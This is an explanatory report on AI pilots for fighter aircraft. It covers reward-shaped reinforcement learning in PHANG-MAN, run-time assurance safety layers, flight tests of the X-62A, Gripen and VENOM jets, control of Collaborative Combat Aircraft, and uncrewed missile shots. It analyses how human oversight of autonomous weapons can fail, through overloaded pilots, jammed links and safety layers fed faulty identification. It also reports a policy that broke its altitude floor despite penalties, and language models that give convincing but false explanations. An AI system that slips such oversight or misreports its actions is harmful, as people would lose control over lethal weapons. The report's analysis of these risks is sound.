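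A program that starts by moving the controls at random will rarely get another fighter inside that cone, so it will have almost no rewards to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. The program gained points for sitting behind its opponent with its nose pointing at it, and for closing in from there. It lost points for letting the opponent do the same, for flying too low, and for getting so close that it would overshoot. Experts, including a former pilot, watched replays, and the team revised the rewards until the program flew the way they wanted.

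The learning algorithm, called soft actor-critic, trains one neural network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate how much reward will follow from them (the critic). The actor tries to maximise the expected total, over all time steps, of

r + α × H

where r is the reward at that step, H is the entropy of the policy (how unpredictable its choice of action is in that state) and α sets how much the unpredictability counts. The second term pays the program to keep experimenting. Where one action earns far more than the others, r outweighs it and the program settles on that action.

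### Three sub-policies and a selector

Lockheed Martin's team trained three separate policies, each able to fight a whole engagement alone. The "control zone" policy manoeuvred for the area behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent cannot remove the advantage. The "aggressive shooter" took the shots that would do the most damage, even if they exposed it to a counter-move. The "conservative shooter" tended to hold a safe scoring position and put more emphasis on evasion.

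The team then froze these policies and trained another network, the policy selector, to choose among them ten times a second. Its reward closely followed the contest's scoring, so it learned to use whichever policy worked best at that point in the fight. Against every opponent, the selector won at least as often as the best single policy, and against many it won considerably more often.

Training started against easy scripted opponents. Once the program was winning more often than losing, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and its own sub-policies. Training a program against copies of itself, called self-play, is useful because the opponents improve along with the learner. The team also used 30 other opponents and scheduled more fights against those that were still winning. Each sub-policy took up to a month to train, and the selector up to a week.

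The version entered in the final won 191, lost 57 and drew 52 of its 300 evaluation fights against three older or simpler Lockheed Martin programs.

At the final event, the four best teams played a knockout tournament and could also fight a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course over five rounds. PHANG-MAN beat the pilot 5–0 but lost the tournament final to Heron Systems' program. Against the pilot, it often attacked head-on or from the side and exploited his mistakes. The result shows that a program can learn to outmanoeuvre an expert when it knows exactly where he is. However, five fights against one pilot are a small sample, and the program had exact information that no radar provides. The fights were simulated, so nobody needed a way to stop the program.

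### Why a learned policy needs something to override it

Before any aircraft was involved, Lockheed Martin's team found that the same networks with the same inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around a millionth, but repeated 50 times a second, they grew until a fight that the program would have won became a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. They solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but it shows how sensitive a learned policy can be to the machine it runs on.

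Penalizing a behavior in training also does not guarantee that a program will avoid it. PHANG-MAN lost points for flying low, yet an early version still flew below the altitude floor in five of 100 fights against the aggressive shooter. The version chosen for the final stayed above the floor in all 300 of its evaluation fights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the program would never fly too low, and one such mistake in a real F-16 could kill the pilot.

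Engineers deal with this by placing separate software, a safety layer, between the policy and the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The main controller, which may be a human or a neural network, produces a command, and the safety layer passes it on unchanged if it would keep the aircraft safe. Otherwise, the layer substitutes a command from a simple backup controller or changes the original as little as necessary.

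The layer has to act while the aircraft can still avoid breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. For a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from his leader, the safe set depends on both the distance between the two aircraft and how fast they are approaching each other.

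The F-16 already carried a system like this for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it contains no machine learning. Engineers can inspect its logic, so they can check it in a way they cannot yet check a large neural network.

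With an AI pilot, the neural network takes the student's place. Engineers can retrain the network without verifying the safety layer again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only as far as the mathematical model matches the real aircraft, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

For oversight, the more important limit is that such a layer can enforce a rule only if it has the information the rule depends on. Software can calculate altitude, distance and closing speed from measurements, and it can check whether an aircraft is inside a permitted area, so commanders could use the layer to forbid shooting outside that area. A rule against attacking airliners is harder to enforce because the layer would need information about which radar contacts are airliners. If that information comes from the same faulty identification the AI pilot uses, the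 layer will allow an attack on a misidentified airliner.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The AI sent its commands to a simulated aircraft inside the jet's flight controls, which eased the move from simulation to real flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the jet made 21 flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed over 100,000 lines of code.

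In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in mock combat. TWZ gives no score, so the published achievement is that the AI could fly these manoeuvres safely near another aircraft. The president of Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, claims that the company's AI pilot wins 99.9 percent of engagements but did not specify the opponents or conditions.

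The AI controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, and did not move the control surfaces directly. Engineers designed the F-16 to be slightly unstable so that it would turn better, and its flight control system makes constant corrections to keep it flyable. A pilot therefore sends requests to that system, and the AI did the same. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) notes that earlier research had found a learned policy unlikely to succeed at moving the surfaces itself.

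Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, is more critical of the AI's inputs. The AI received the opponent's data from the opponent, not from its own sensors, and that data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits every second. Someone has to decide how to condense that stream into something a policy can use, which the X-62A flights did not address. A real enemy also does not report his position, and Search adds that the tests included neither a contested environment nor an uncooperative opponent.

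Two safeguards could stop the AI. Automatic "safety trips" kept the aircraft within set flight limits, prevented collisions and restricted the use of weapons. Safety pilots aboard could also disengage the AI, according to Strauss (2024), in *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* These safeguards were necessary because, as the Test Pilot School's commandant James Valpiani acknowledged, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning software for systems on which safe flight depends. An experimental jet can fly without that certification as long as people and simpler software are available to take over, but an operational aircraft with nobody aboard would have no safety pilot.

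### Centaur and combat beyond visual range

In combat beyond visual range, each side detects and shoots at aircraft that are too far away to see. The skill is in getting into position to fire a missile while staying out of reach of the enemy's missiles. In 2025, Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and the German company Helsing tested an AI pilot called Centaur for this type of fighting, with funding from Sweden's defence procurement agency.

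Centaur learned by self-play in a Gripen simulator. Sprenger (2025) reports in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* that the companies estimate it gathered the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's experience. Given the limits of simulation, the figure is a better measure of computing speed than of readiness for war. Putting Centaur into a Gripen E took about six months. The aircraft's design helped because it separates mission software from the software that is critical to safe flight, as Donald (2025) explains in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*. Engineers can therefore replace the mission software without repeating the expensive tests that clear the aircraft to fly.

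The companies made three flights over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June. On the third, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes runs with different starting distances, speeds and angles. An early-warning aircraft gave both sides extra target data and directions, but in some runs the testers cut off this command-and-control support to see how Centaur performed without it. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft, then signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile.

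Helsing (2025) states that Centaur had full control of the manoeuvring and used data from the Gripen's own sensors, while a safety pilot could take back control at any time. That would make it a harder test than the X-62A's, because the software had to work with what a radar and other sensors detected. However, Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that the pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Saab specifies a real opponent only for the third flight, so Centaur may have fought simulated aircraft on the other two, but that would not settle who was moving the controls on the third. The companies' statements are more direct evidence on that point, but the companies have a product to sell.

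Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive who flew with Centaur as a test pilot, said that some human pilots would still have a chance against an AI-supported opponent but that this would "change fast". Helsing already claims "human-level capabilities". Neither company supports these statements with a count of wins and losses. Centaur tracked the other aircraft with real sensors, which was an advance over receiving its position, but it did not have to identify the aircraft because the companies knew in advance that it was the opponent. The pilot still decided whether to fire, and so was in the loop for weapons, but was on the loop for flying.

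### VENOM and the move to ordinary sensors

DARPA had planned to tackle the missing sensors well before Centaur flew. In 2022 it announced a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), to address what its notice called "previously avoided dimensions" of the problem. These included sensors, larger battles and changing conditions, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). DARPA wanted software that could work with sensors, electronic warfare and weapons in realistic surroundings.

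For its flights, AIR uses standard F-16s fitted with an equipment package called VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model. The package connects the AI to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software. It includes an automatic throttle, so the AI can control thrust as well as direction (Shephard, *USAF’s VENOM programme advances with modifications and autonomous testing*). The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. King (2026) reports in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* that the modified aircraft made their first flights in June 2026, to check that they were safe, and that an AI first flew one in July.

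On that July flight, from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI, and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) describes this as a test of autonomous control of flight. AIR is supposed to add combat with live sensors, which this flight did not test. The agency has put more than $132 million into the programme, according to Aerospace America, and declined to say which contractors built the AI.

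Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the AI on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. On the VENOM aircraft it will have the same sensors and communications as a pilot in the operational fleet, and must make decisions with the same gaps in its knowledge. He called this "a sea change" from all earlier DARPA and Air Force work on AI in air combat. Although Valpiani had every reason to defend the X-62A tests, his description confirms Search's criticism of them.

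The plan resembles a new fighter pilot's training. The AI starts with close dogfights against one opponent, then fights at increasing distances until the opponent is beyond visual range. It then flies two against two, coordinating with a wingman and dividing targets, and finally four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new human pilot one to two years to master. The testers also plan to add electronic warfare and simulated missiles at some point. By September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and combat beyond visual range was the next step.

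If AIR carries out this plan, it will produce the first substantial American evidence on whether a learned policy can fight with incomplete and misleading information, the main doubt Browne and colleagues raised. Good results would weaken their case considerably. But telling opponents from wingmen in an exercise is easier than identifying aircraft in a war, because an exercise has a fixed number of participants, all known to the organisers. An AI could do well in the exercise by treating every aircraft outside its team as hostile, but doing the same over a real border could lead it to shoot down an airliner or an ally.

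The steps Valpiani listed include obeying safety and training rules, but not judging whether an attack would be lawful. A pilot deciding whether to shoot may have to consider whether an aircraft is trying to surrender, or who it might fall on. PHANG-MAN's reward did not cover such questions, and more practice at winning dogfights would not teach a program to answer them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against discussing military AI as one thing, because criticisms of one system often do not apply to another. Evidence in favour of one system often does not apply to another either. A program that flies an F-16 superbly may be unable to recognise what it is shooting at, so that ability needs its own tests.

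The tests have also not dealt with how to stop an AI pilot from outside the aircraft. In the X-62A, the Gripen and the VENOM F-16s, the person who can intervene sits in the cockpit, sees and feels what the aircraft is doing, and needs no radio link to take over. The uncrewed jets that are supposed to use this software will have only automatic limits aboard, and any human intervention will depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

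## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft: autonomy under a nearby pilot

The U.S. Air Force plans to replace the safety pilot in the cockpit with a pilot in another aircraft nearby. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is producing uncrewed jets to fight alongside crewed fighters. A fighter pilot will assign tasks to each jet, and software aboard the jet will control how it carries them out. This keeps a person close to the fight, but that person has to direct the jets while flying a fighter and trying to survive.

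The first two types of CCA are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which first flew that October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. In June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force ordered both into production and dropped the "Y", which marks a prototype, from their names. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force would not disclose the value of the contracts or how many of each aircraft it was buying. In its 2027 budget request, the Air Force asked Congress for the first time for money to buy CCAs and not just develop them.

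The long-term goal is about 1,000 aircraft. In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, and by October it was planning to have 500 combat-ready by 2032, as Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. If it buys only slightly more than 150 by the end of the decade, it will need almost 350 more within two or three years to reach 500. None had entered operational service by the end of 2026, but airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had flown the YFQ-44A in an exercise, and the YFQ-42A had fired its first missile.

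### Two layers of software

The Air Force is buying the aircraft and their AI pilots separately. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that flight autonomy is closely tied to one airframe and comes with it, while mission autonomy takes the pilot's place. When a human operator orders a CCA into the air, the mission software sends a takeoff command to the flight software.

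The two layers communicate through a standard interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns and has published. Any mission software that follows the standard should be able to fly any aircraft that follows it, so developers should not need to tailor the software to each type of aircraft.

Two flights in February 2026 tested mission autonomy software on Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours on Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software while an operator on the ground sent it mission-level commands. Anduril's YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched in flight to Anduril's own program, Lattice. Anduril reported that Lattice flew the same test points as Hivemind.

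The second flight is good evidence that one aircraft can accept two companies' software. The evidence that one program can fly both CCAs was weaker at that point. Shield AI had flown Hivemind on the older MQ-20 drone, on which the General Atomics CCA is based, but on the CCA itself only in simulation. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page, advertises swaps between platforms "in hours rather than months", while a Shield AI employee said that integrating Hivemind with a new platform takes weeks. Both could be true if the first figure applies only after the initial integration.

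The standard makes suppliers easier to replace. Six companies are in a six-year pool of software suppliers, and the Air Force has paid three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to compete in the first of two six-month rounds. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 but can license software from any of the six throughout the contract. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a company will receive its full licensing fee only if its software provides a combat capability that meets its users' needs.

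The main benefit for testing is that engineers can change the mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. Saab found the same benefit with the Gripen E. But airworthiness only concerns whether an aircraft flies safely. The mission software controls tactics, so a faulty update could lead a CCA to pursue the wrong aircraft while still flying safely. Engineers therefore still have to test the software's decisions.

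It is unclear how often they would have to do so, because the Air Force wants to update the software very quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use the aircraft. He hopes his pilots will be able to fly, criticise the software and return the next day to a corrected version, according to *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026). Jensen and his colleagues also say that pilots learn to trust the software by watching it do the right thing many times in many situations. Frequent updates would make that trust harder to build, because a pilot who has learned how one version behaves knows less about the next and may not notice what has changed. They will also complicate the Pentagon's policy of reviewing autonomous weapons before fielding them.

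Open Arsenal also promises to update the whole uncrewed fleet at once, so a mistake in an update would reach every aircraft. Flying two companies' programs side by side would offer some protection against such mistakes and against the shared vulnerability that Browne and colleagues described. Choosing one main supplier gives up part of that protection, although the pool would make a replacement quicker to find.

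The effect on accountability is mixed. If the aircraft recorded the messages between the mission software and the flight software, investigators could compare what one commanded with what the other did after an accident or a wrongful attack, which would help them establish whose product failed. But more parties would be involved than with a single manufacturer: an aircraft maker, a software company, the government office responsible for the interface, the unit that accepted the latest update, and the pilot who gave the order. A similar spread of responsibility helped everyone involved avoid prison after the Black Hawk shoot-down of 1994.

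Jensen wants pilots to be able to question the software after a flight, as they question one another. He envisions asking a large language model what the aircraft did at a certain time and place, and why. Developers are still working on this. Such a tool could save pilots hours of reading engineering data, but language models can produce convincing explanations unrelated to the real cause. An investigator would therefore also need the underlying records, particularly if the same company supplied both the AI pilot and the language model.

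### One order from an F-22

In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The Air Force said he gave it "high-level directives" but did not specify them. The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test* notes that the announcement also omitted the date, the location and the supplier of the autonomy software.

Earlier tests give a better idea of what such an order involves. A year before, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet in his cockpit to control an MQ-20 standing in for a CCA, sending commands over a data link between the two aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* describes the equipment. In another MQ-20 test in early 2026, the orders included flying to waypoints, mounting a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat, according to Bolt Flight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates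 F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming*.

In a combat air patrol, where an aircraft guards an area of sky, the pilot and the CCA's software divide the work. The pilot selects the task and the area, and the fighter's radio transmits them. The mission software aboard the CCA then has to plan a route, choose a height, speed and flight pattern, and keep clear of other aircraft. It sends commands through A-GRA to the flight software, which moves the controls. Meanwhile, the CCA reports its position and what its sensors detect, and the pilot can change the order.

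None of this requires the pilot to steer. The software makes the rapid corrections aboard the aircraft, so the delay that ruined dogfights in Thirtyacre's simulator matters much less. A half-second delay in the order only makes the patrol start half a second late.

ExecutiveGov reports that in the October test, the YFQ-44A's software interpreted the directives and flew real manoeuvres but only simulated the combat tasks. The test, in which one fighter directed one CCA, showed that a pilot can delegate flying to a CCA from a fighter's cockpit. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists much of what remains to be shown: how the aircraft copes with electronic interference, what it does when it can no longer receive instructions, and how someone authorises the use of its weapons.

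It is only partly clear how much control humans keep over weapons. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital target", which existed only as data, and the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans retained oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean a human in the loop or on it. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes the 2025 test with the MQ-20 as on-the-loop control, but that test involved no weapon, and a pilot can reasonably give software more freedom over a route than over a missile.

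### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that the mental workload was already overwhelming operators. Once the Air Force has connected everything, he said, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey wants the controls to work like a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. He argued that the system isn't good enough yet if the person responsible for deciding what to shoot doesn't find the decision largely intuitive.

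The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one pilot will direct, but past suggestions range from three to eight. Suppose, for illustration, that each CCA needs a decision every two minutes and that the pilot takes ten seconds to understand the situation and answer. Three CCAs would take up a quarter of his time and eight would take up two-thirds, leaving the rest for flying his own aircraft and looking for the enemy. Requests would also tend to arrive together, because several CCAs would detect the same group of enemy fighters at about the same moment.

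An overloaded pilot's control over a CCA depends largely on what the aircraft does when he fails to answer. If it must wait for his consent, he can be slow without causing a wrongful attack, although he may miss the chance to fire or lose the aircraft. If it may attack unless he objects, he has no control over any attack he fails to notice. Even requiring consent doesn't give him real control if he approves requests without examining them, which is the quickest way to clear a backlog.

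The Air Force can reduce the pilot's workload by showing him less information or asking him for fewer decisions. If the software condenses eight sensor feeds into one symbol marked "hostile", he can decide quickly, but he would need some indication of how certain the identification is and what it is based on. If he makes fewer decisions, he has to give broader orders, such as permission to attack anything hostile within an area for the next ten minutes. He may be able to think one such order through properly, but he gives it before he knows which aircraft will appear.

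Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, reports that pilots first demanded as much data and detailed control as possible, then asked for less as they gained confidence, especially in simulators. They may have learned which information they didn't need, or they may have stopped checking. Instructors could distinguish between these explanations by secretly feeding a wrong identification into a simulated mission and counting how many pilots catch it. That count would be more useful than a survey of how much the pilots trust the system.

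Cropsey's aims are hard to combine. In February he said that the human brain had to "stay wrapped around the decision space", so that a pilot could judge the software's inputs and outputs. In December he wanted faster and "more lethal" decisions, though he added that speed must not become reckless driving. A simple, fast control is an improvement for orders to patrol or return. But a phone is a poor model for weapon release, because a person who taps the wrong thing on a phone can usually undo it. For weapon release, the designers may have to slow the pilot down deliberately or assign fewer aircraft to each pilot.

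An overloaded pilot can still choose which CCAs to send, where to send them and when to call them back. These choices give the pilot real control over the mission, more than a commander would have over a platform-integrated system once it had switched off its links, but they do not amount to judging each target.

### Several aircraft or one

The CCA programme divides the capabilities Byrnes wanted in one aircraft among several. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, calls it a "system of systems", in which several types of uncrewed aircraft with different missions team up with crewed fighters. By Maier's criteria, the phrase fits the programme better than it would fit a single aircraft, because at least the fighters can work alone.

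Dividing the work should make each uncrewed aircraft cheaper, because a CCA that carries missiles can use data from another aircraft's sensors. The only available price is an estimate in a Russian report, ЦАМТО's *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, of no more than $30 million per CCA, or about a third of the price of an F-35A fighter. That would be a large saving, but well short of the tenfold reduction that Kreuzer thought enthusiasts were expecting. The report also gives a ratio of two CCAs to each crewed fighter, so a team of three would cost roughly $150 million, most of it for the fighter. An air force that already owns the fighters can ignore much of that cost for now, but one starting from nothing might find a self-contained UCAV cheaper even if each cost twice as much as a CCA.

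Losing one self-contained aircraft doesn't disable the others, but CCAs depend on the pilot directing them. When a CCA goes down, the military loses money and some missiles, and the pilot can send another. Losing the fighter means losing a pilot and leaving several CCAs with no one to direct them. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps hope to limit that damage by letting their operators pass control of uncrewed aircraft to one another, but this works only if another operator is within reach and has attention to spare.

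In *Killing Me Softly*, MacDonald and Howell (2020) argue for sharing much more data across the force. They surveyed more than 250 types of uncrewed aircraft in 2019 and found 16 UCAV projects, all still in development, including three for expendable aircraft that pilots could control locally. Developers were adding AI to one platform at a time, with custom software for each and nothing to join the results together. MacDonald and Howell instead wanted a centralised AI core to combine data from the whole force, and a decentralised "nervous system" to connect it to the aircraft. In this design, which is close to the opposite of the FQ-X, uncrewed aircraft are "sensing organs" that collect information for the rest of the force.

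A shared core would help with perception. A decoy that imitates a friendly fighter's radar might fool one aircraft but not a second one watching from the side with an infrared camera. Political leaders and commanders would also have one place to set limits and check whether the software obeyed them. But an error in the core would affect the entire force, and an enemy would know exactly what to attack.

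Getting the data to the core is harder. MacDonald and Howell expect an advanced enemy to restrict wireless links, radio and GPS, and they recommend software that runs aboard the aircraft and a network that needs to transfer very little. An aircraft could send short reports of what it has identified instead of raw sensor data. The core would then be combining identifications that each aircraft had already made separately, and it would be less likely to detect an error in one of them. A-GRA addresses their complaint about custom software by giving different aircraft a common interface, but this does not by itself combine what the aircraft detect.

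The CCA's link is easier to protect than a Reaper's because the fighter is much closer than a satellite, so its signal arrives stronger and a jammer needs more power to drown it out. But every transmission risks revealing the fighter, which depends on stealth. Browne and colleagues objected that controlling CCAs makes the fighter a more valuable target.

A CCA will eventually lose its link during a fight, so someone must decide beforehand what it does next. It could fly home, which is safe but lets an enemy remove it from the battle with a jammer. It could continue its patrol without shooting. Or it could keep attacking under its last orders. In that case, if its own sensors were good enough to find and identify a target, it would be a platform-integrated system while the link was down. The same airframe can do any of these, depending on the mission software and the orders loaded into it,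 which the Air Force has worked hard to make easy to change.

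## Early missile shots by uncrewed jets: Kızılelma, Ghost Bat and YFQ-42A

Between November 2025 and November 2026, four types of uncrewed jet fired radar-guided missiles in air-combat tests. Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's Ghost Bat each destroyed a target drone. The two American CCAs, the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A, fired at simulated targets. Because a missile needs information about its target, the tests help show which jets could find targets themselves and which depended on other aircraft.

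Uncrewed aircraft had fired air-to-air missiles before the Kızılelma did. A Predator fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 in 2002 before the MiG shot it down, and a Reaper destroyed a target drone in 2017, according to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*. Both used short-range, heat-seeking missiles. Baykar, the Turkish manufacturer, calls the Kızılelma "the first and only platform in the world" to demonstrate air-to-air combat in its announcement *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025). European Security & Defence (2025) corrected this by pointing to the Reaper. Baykar's narrower claim, that no uncrewed fighter had previously destroyed a jet-powered target beyond visual range, is more defensible.

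At these longer ranges, the aircraft gives the missile the target's position, speed and direction before launch. The missile heads for where the target should be, and an aircraft may send it corrections by data link on the way. Near the end, the missile switches on a small radar in its nose, called a seeker, and homes in by itself. The Turkish Gökdoğan missile has such a seeker and a range of more than 65 kilometres, according to Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*. The AIM-120, which the other three jets fired, works in much the same way. Unlike a laser-guided Hellfire, which a Reaper crew steers to its target, neither missile needs a person to steer it after launch, so permission to fire is usually the last human decision in the engagement.

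### Kızılelma: the jet's own radar

Baykar announced the Turkish test on 30 November 2025. The company and Yaylali date the firing to 29 November, while TWZ dates it to the 28th. The Kızılelma flew with five F-16s off the Black Sea coast near Sinop. By Baykar's account, the Kızılelma's Murad radar detected and tracked a fast, jet-powered target drone, and the aircraft then fired a Gökdoğan missile from under its wing. A camera on the target recorded an almost head-on hit.

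TWZ points out that the F-16s could have supplied the target data instead, both before launch and during the missile's flight. A secure data link was working throughout the engagement, which would have made this possible but doesn't prove it happened. Ten days earlier, according to Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025), the Kızılelma had locked its own radar onto an F-16 and fired a simulated missile at it. If so, it could probably have tracked the drone without help. Most of this evidence comes from two companies with equipment to sell, Baykar and the radar's maker, Aselsan.

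Baykar doesn't say who controlled the aircraft or authorised the shot. TWZ suggests that control could have come from the F-16s, a ground station or both. The head of the Turkish air force, the commander of its combat forces and Baykar's chairman all watched from F-16s. *Not today, but soon* (2026), on the Australian commentary site The Strategist, makes the plausible but unconfirmed argument that Baykar and the air force almost certainly wanted tight control over a first test, and that someone in an F-16 most likely authorised the shot.

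### Ghost Bat: another aircraft's tracking

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, designed in Australia, fired its missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* gives the date as 8 December 2025. Boeing (2025) describes the steps more fully than Baykar did. The Ghost Bat took off separately from two crewed aircraft, a Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a large radar to detect other aircraft early. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat. The Super Hornet flew in formation with it, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat moved into position, received permission from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120. The missile destroyed a jet-powered Phoenix drone, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

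Either the Super Hornet's crew or the E-7A's operator could have stopped this attack, by withholding the target data or permission respectively. Boeing still calls it an "autonomous weapon engagement". The Ghost Bat's software may have worked out how to reach a firing position, but Boeing does not say how detailed the operator's orders were. Boeing also does not say which aircraft detected the target first. The Strategist credits the Super Hornet's crew, but the E-7A is designed to detect aircraft at long range, and its operators could have told the crew where to look.

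According to The Strategist, the Ghost Bat may have relied on the Super Hornet's data because it had no radar of its own. Using another aircraft's data can also be an advantage, because the jet can approach without switching on a radar that would reveal its presence.

### YFQ-42A: a target made of data

The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 over the China Lake range in California in November 2026. In *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), General Atomics emphasises that the aircraft was the first CCA to fire a missile from an internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that carrying weapons inside keeps the aircraft's radar signature small, which could decide whether it survives near an enemy.

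The YFQ-42A fired a live AMRAAM at a "digital" target, D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. The jet needed an artificial track of the target's position and movement, but General Atomics does not explain where that track came from. The missile's seeker had no real aircraft to home in on, so the test could not cover the end of a normal engagement. It could show that the missile left the bay cleanly and that the jet carried out the order to fire.

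The YFQ-44A's test in July 2026 gives a better idea of the likely procedure. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), said that the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed". *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert, which normally means that it carried no explosive warhead. A human presumably ordered the November shot too. Before that shot, the Air Force had flown the YFQ-42A with inert missiles to check that it followed operators' commands precisely.

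| | Kızılelma | Ghost Bat | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 November 2025 (TWZ: 28 November) | 8 December 2025 | November 2026; day unknown |
| Missile | Gökdoğan | AIM-120 | AIM-120 |
| Target | Jet-powered drone | Jet-powered Phoenix drone | Digital; no physical aircraft |
| Which aircraft detected it | Kızılelma, according to Baykar | Super Hornet, according to The Strategist; Boeing does not specify | None |
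| Which aircraft tracked it | Kızılelma, according to Baykar | Super Hornet | None; source of the artificial track unknown |
| Whose data guided the missile before its seeker took over | Probably Kızılelma's, possibly the F-16s' | Super Hornet's at launch; any later corrections unknown | Unknown |
| Who gave permission | Unknown; probably a person in an F-16 | Operator aboard the E-7A | Unknown person; Air Force policy requires a human operator |
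| What else remains unclear | Who controlled the jet and who identified the target | How much the software decided about manoeuvring | Where the operator was and what the software did |

### Onboard and outside targeting data

If the Kızılelma and the Ghost Bat had each lost their data links just before firing, the Ghost Bat would have stopped receiving the target's position and could not have continued unless it had a suitable sensor of its own. If Baykar's account is accurate, the Kızılelma would still have had a radar track and a missile, and would have lacked only permission to fire.

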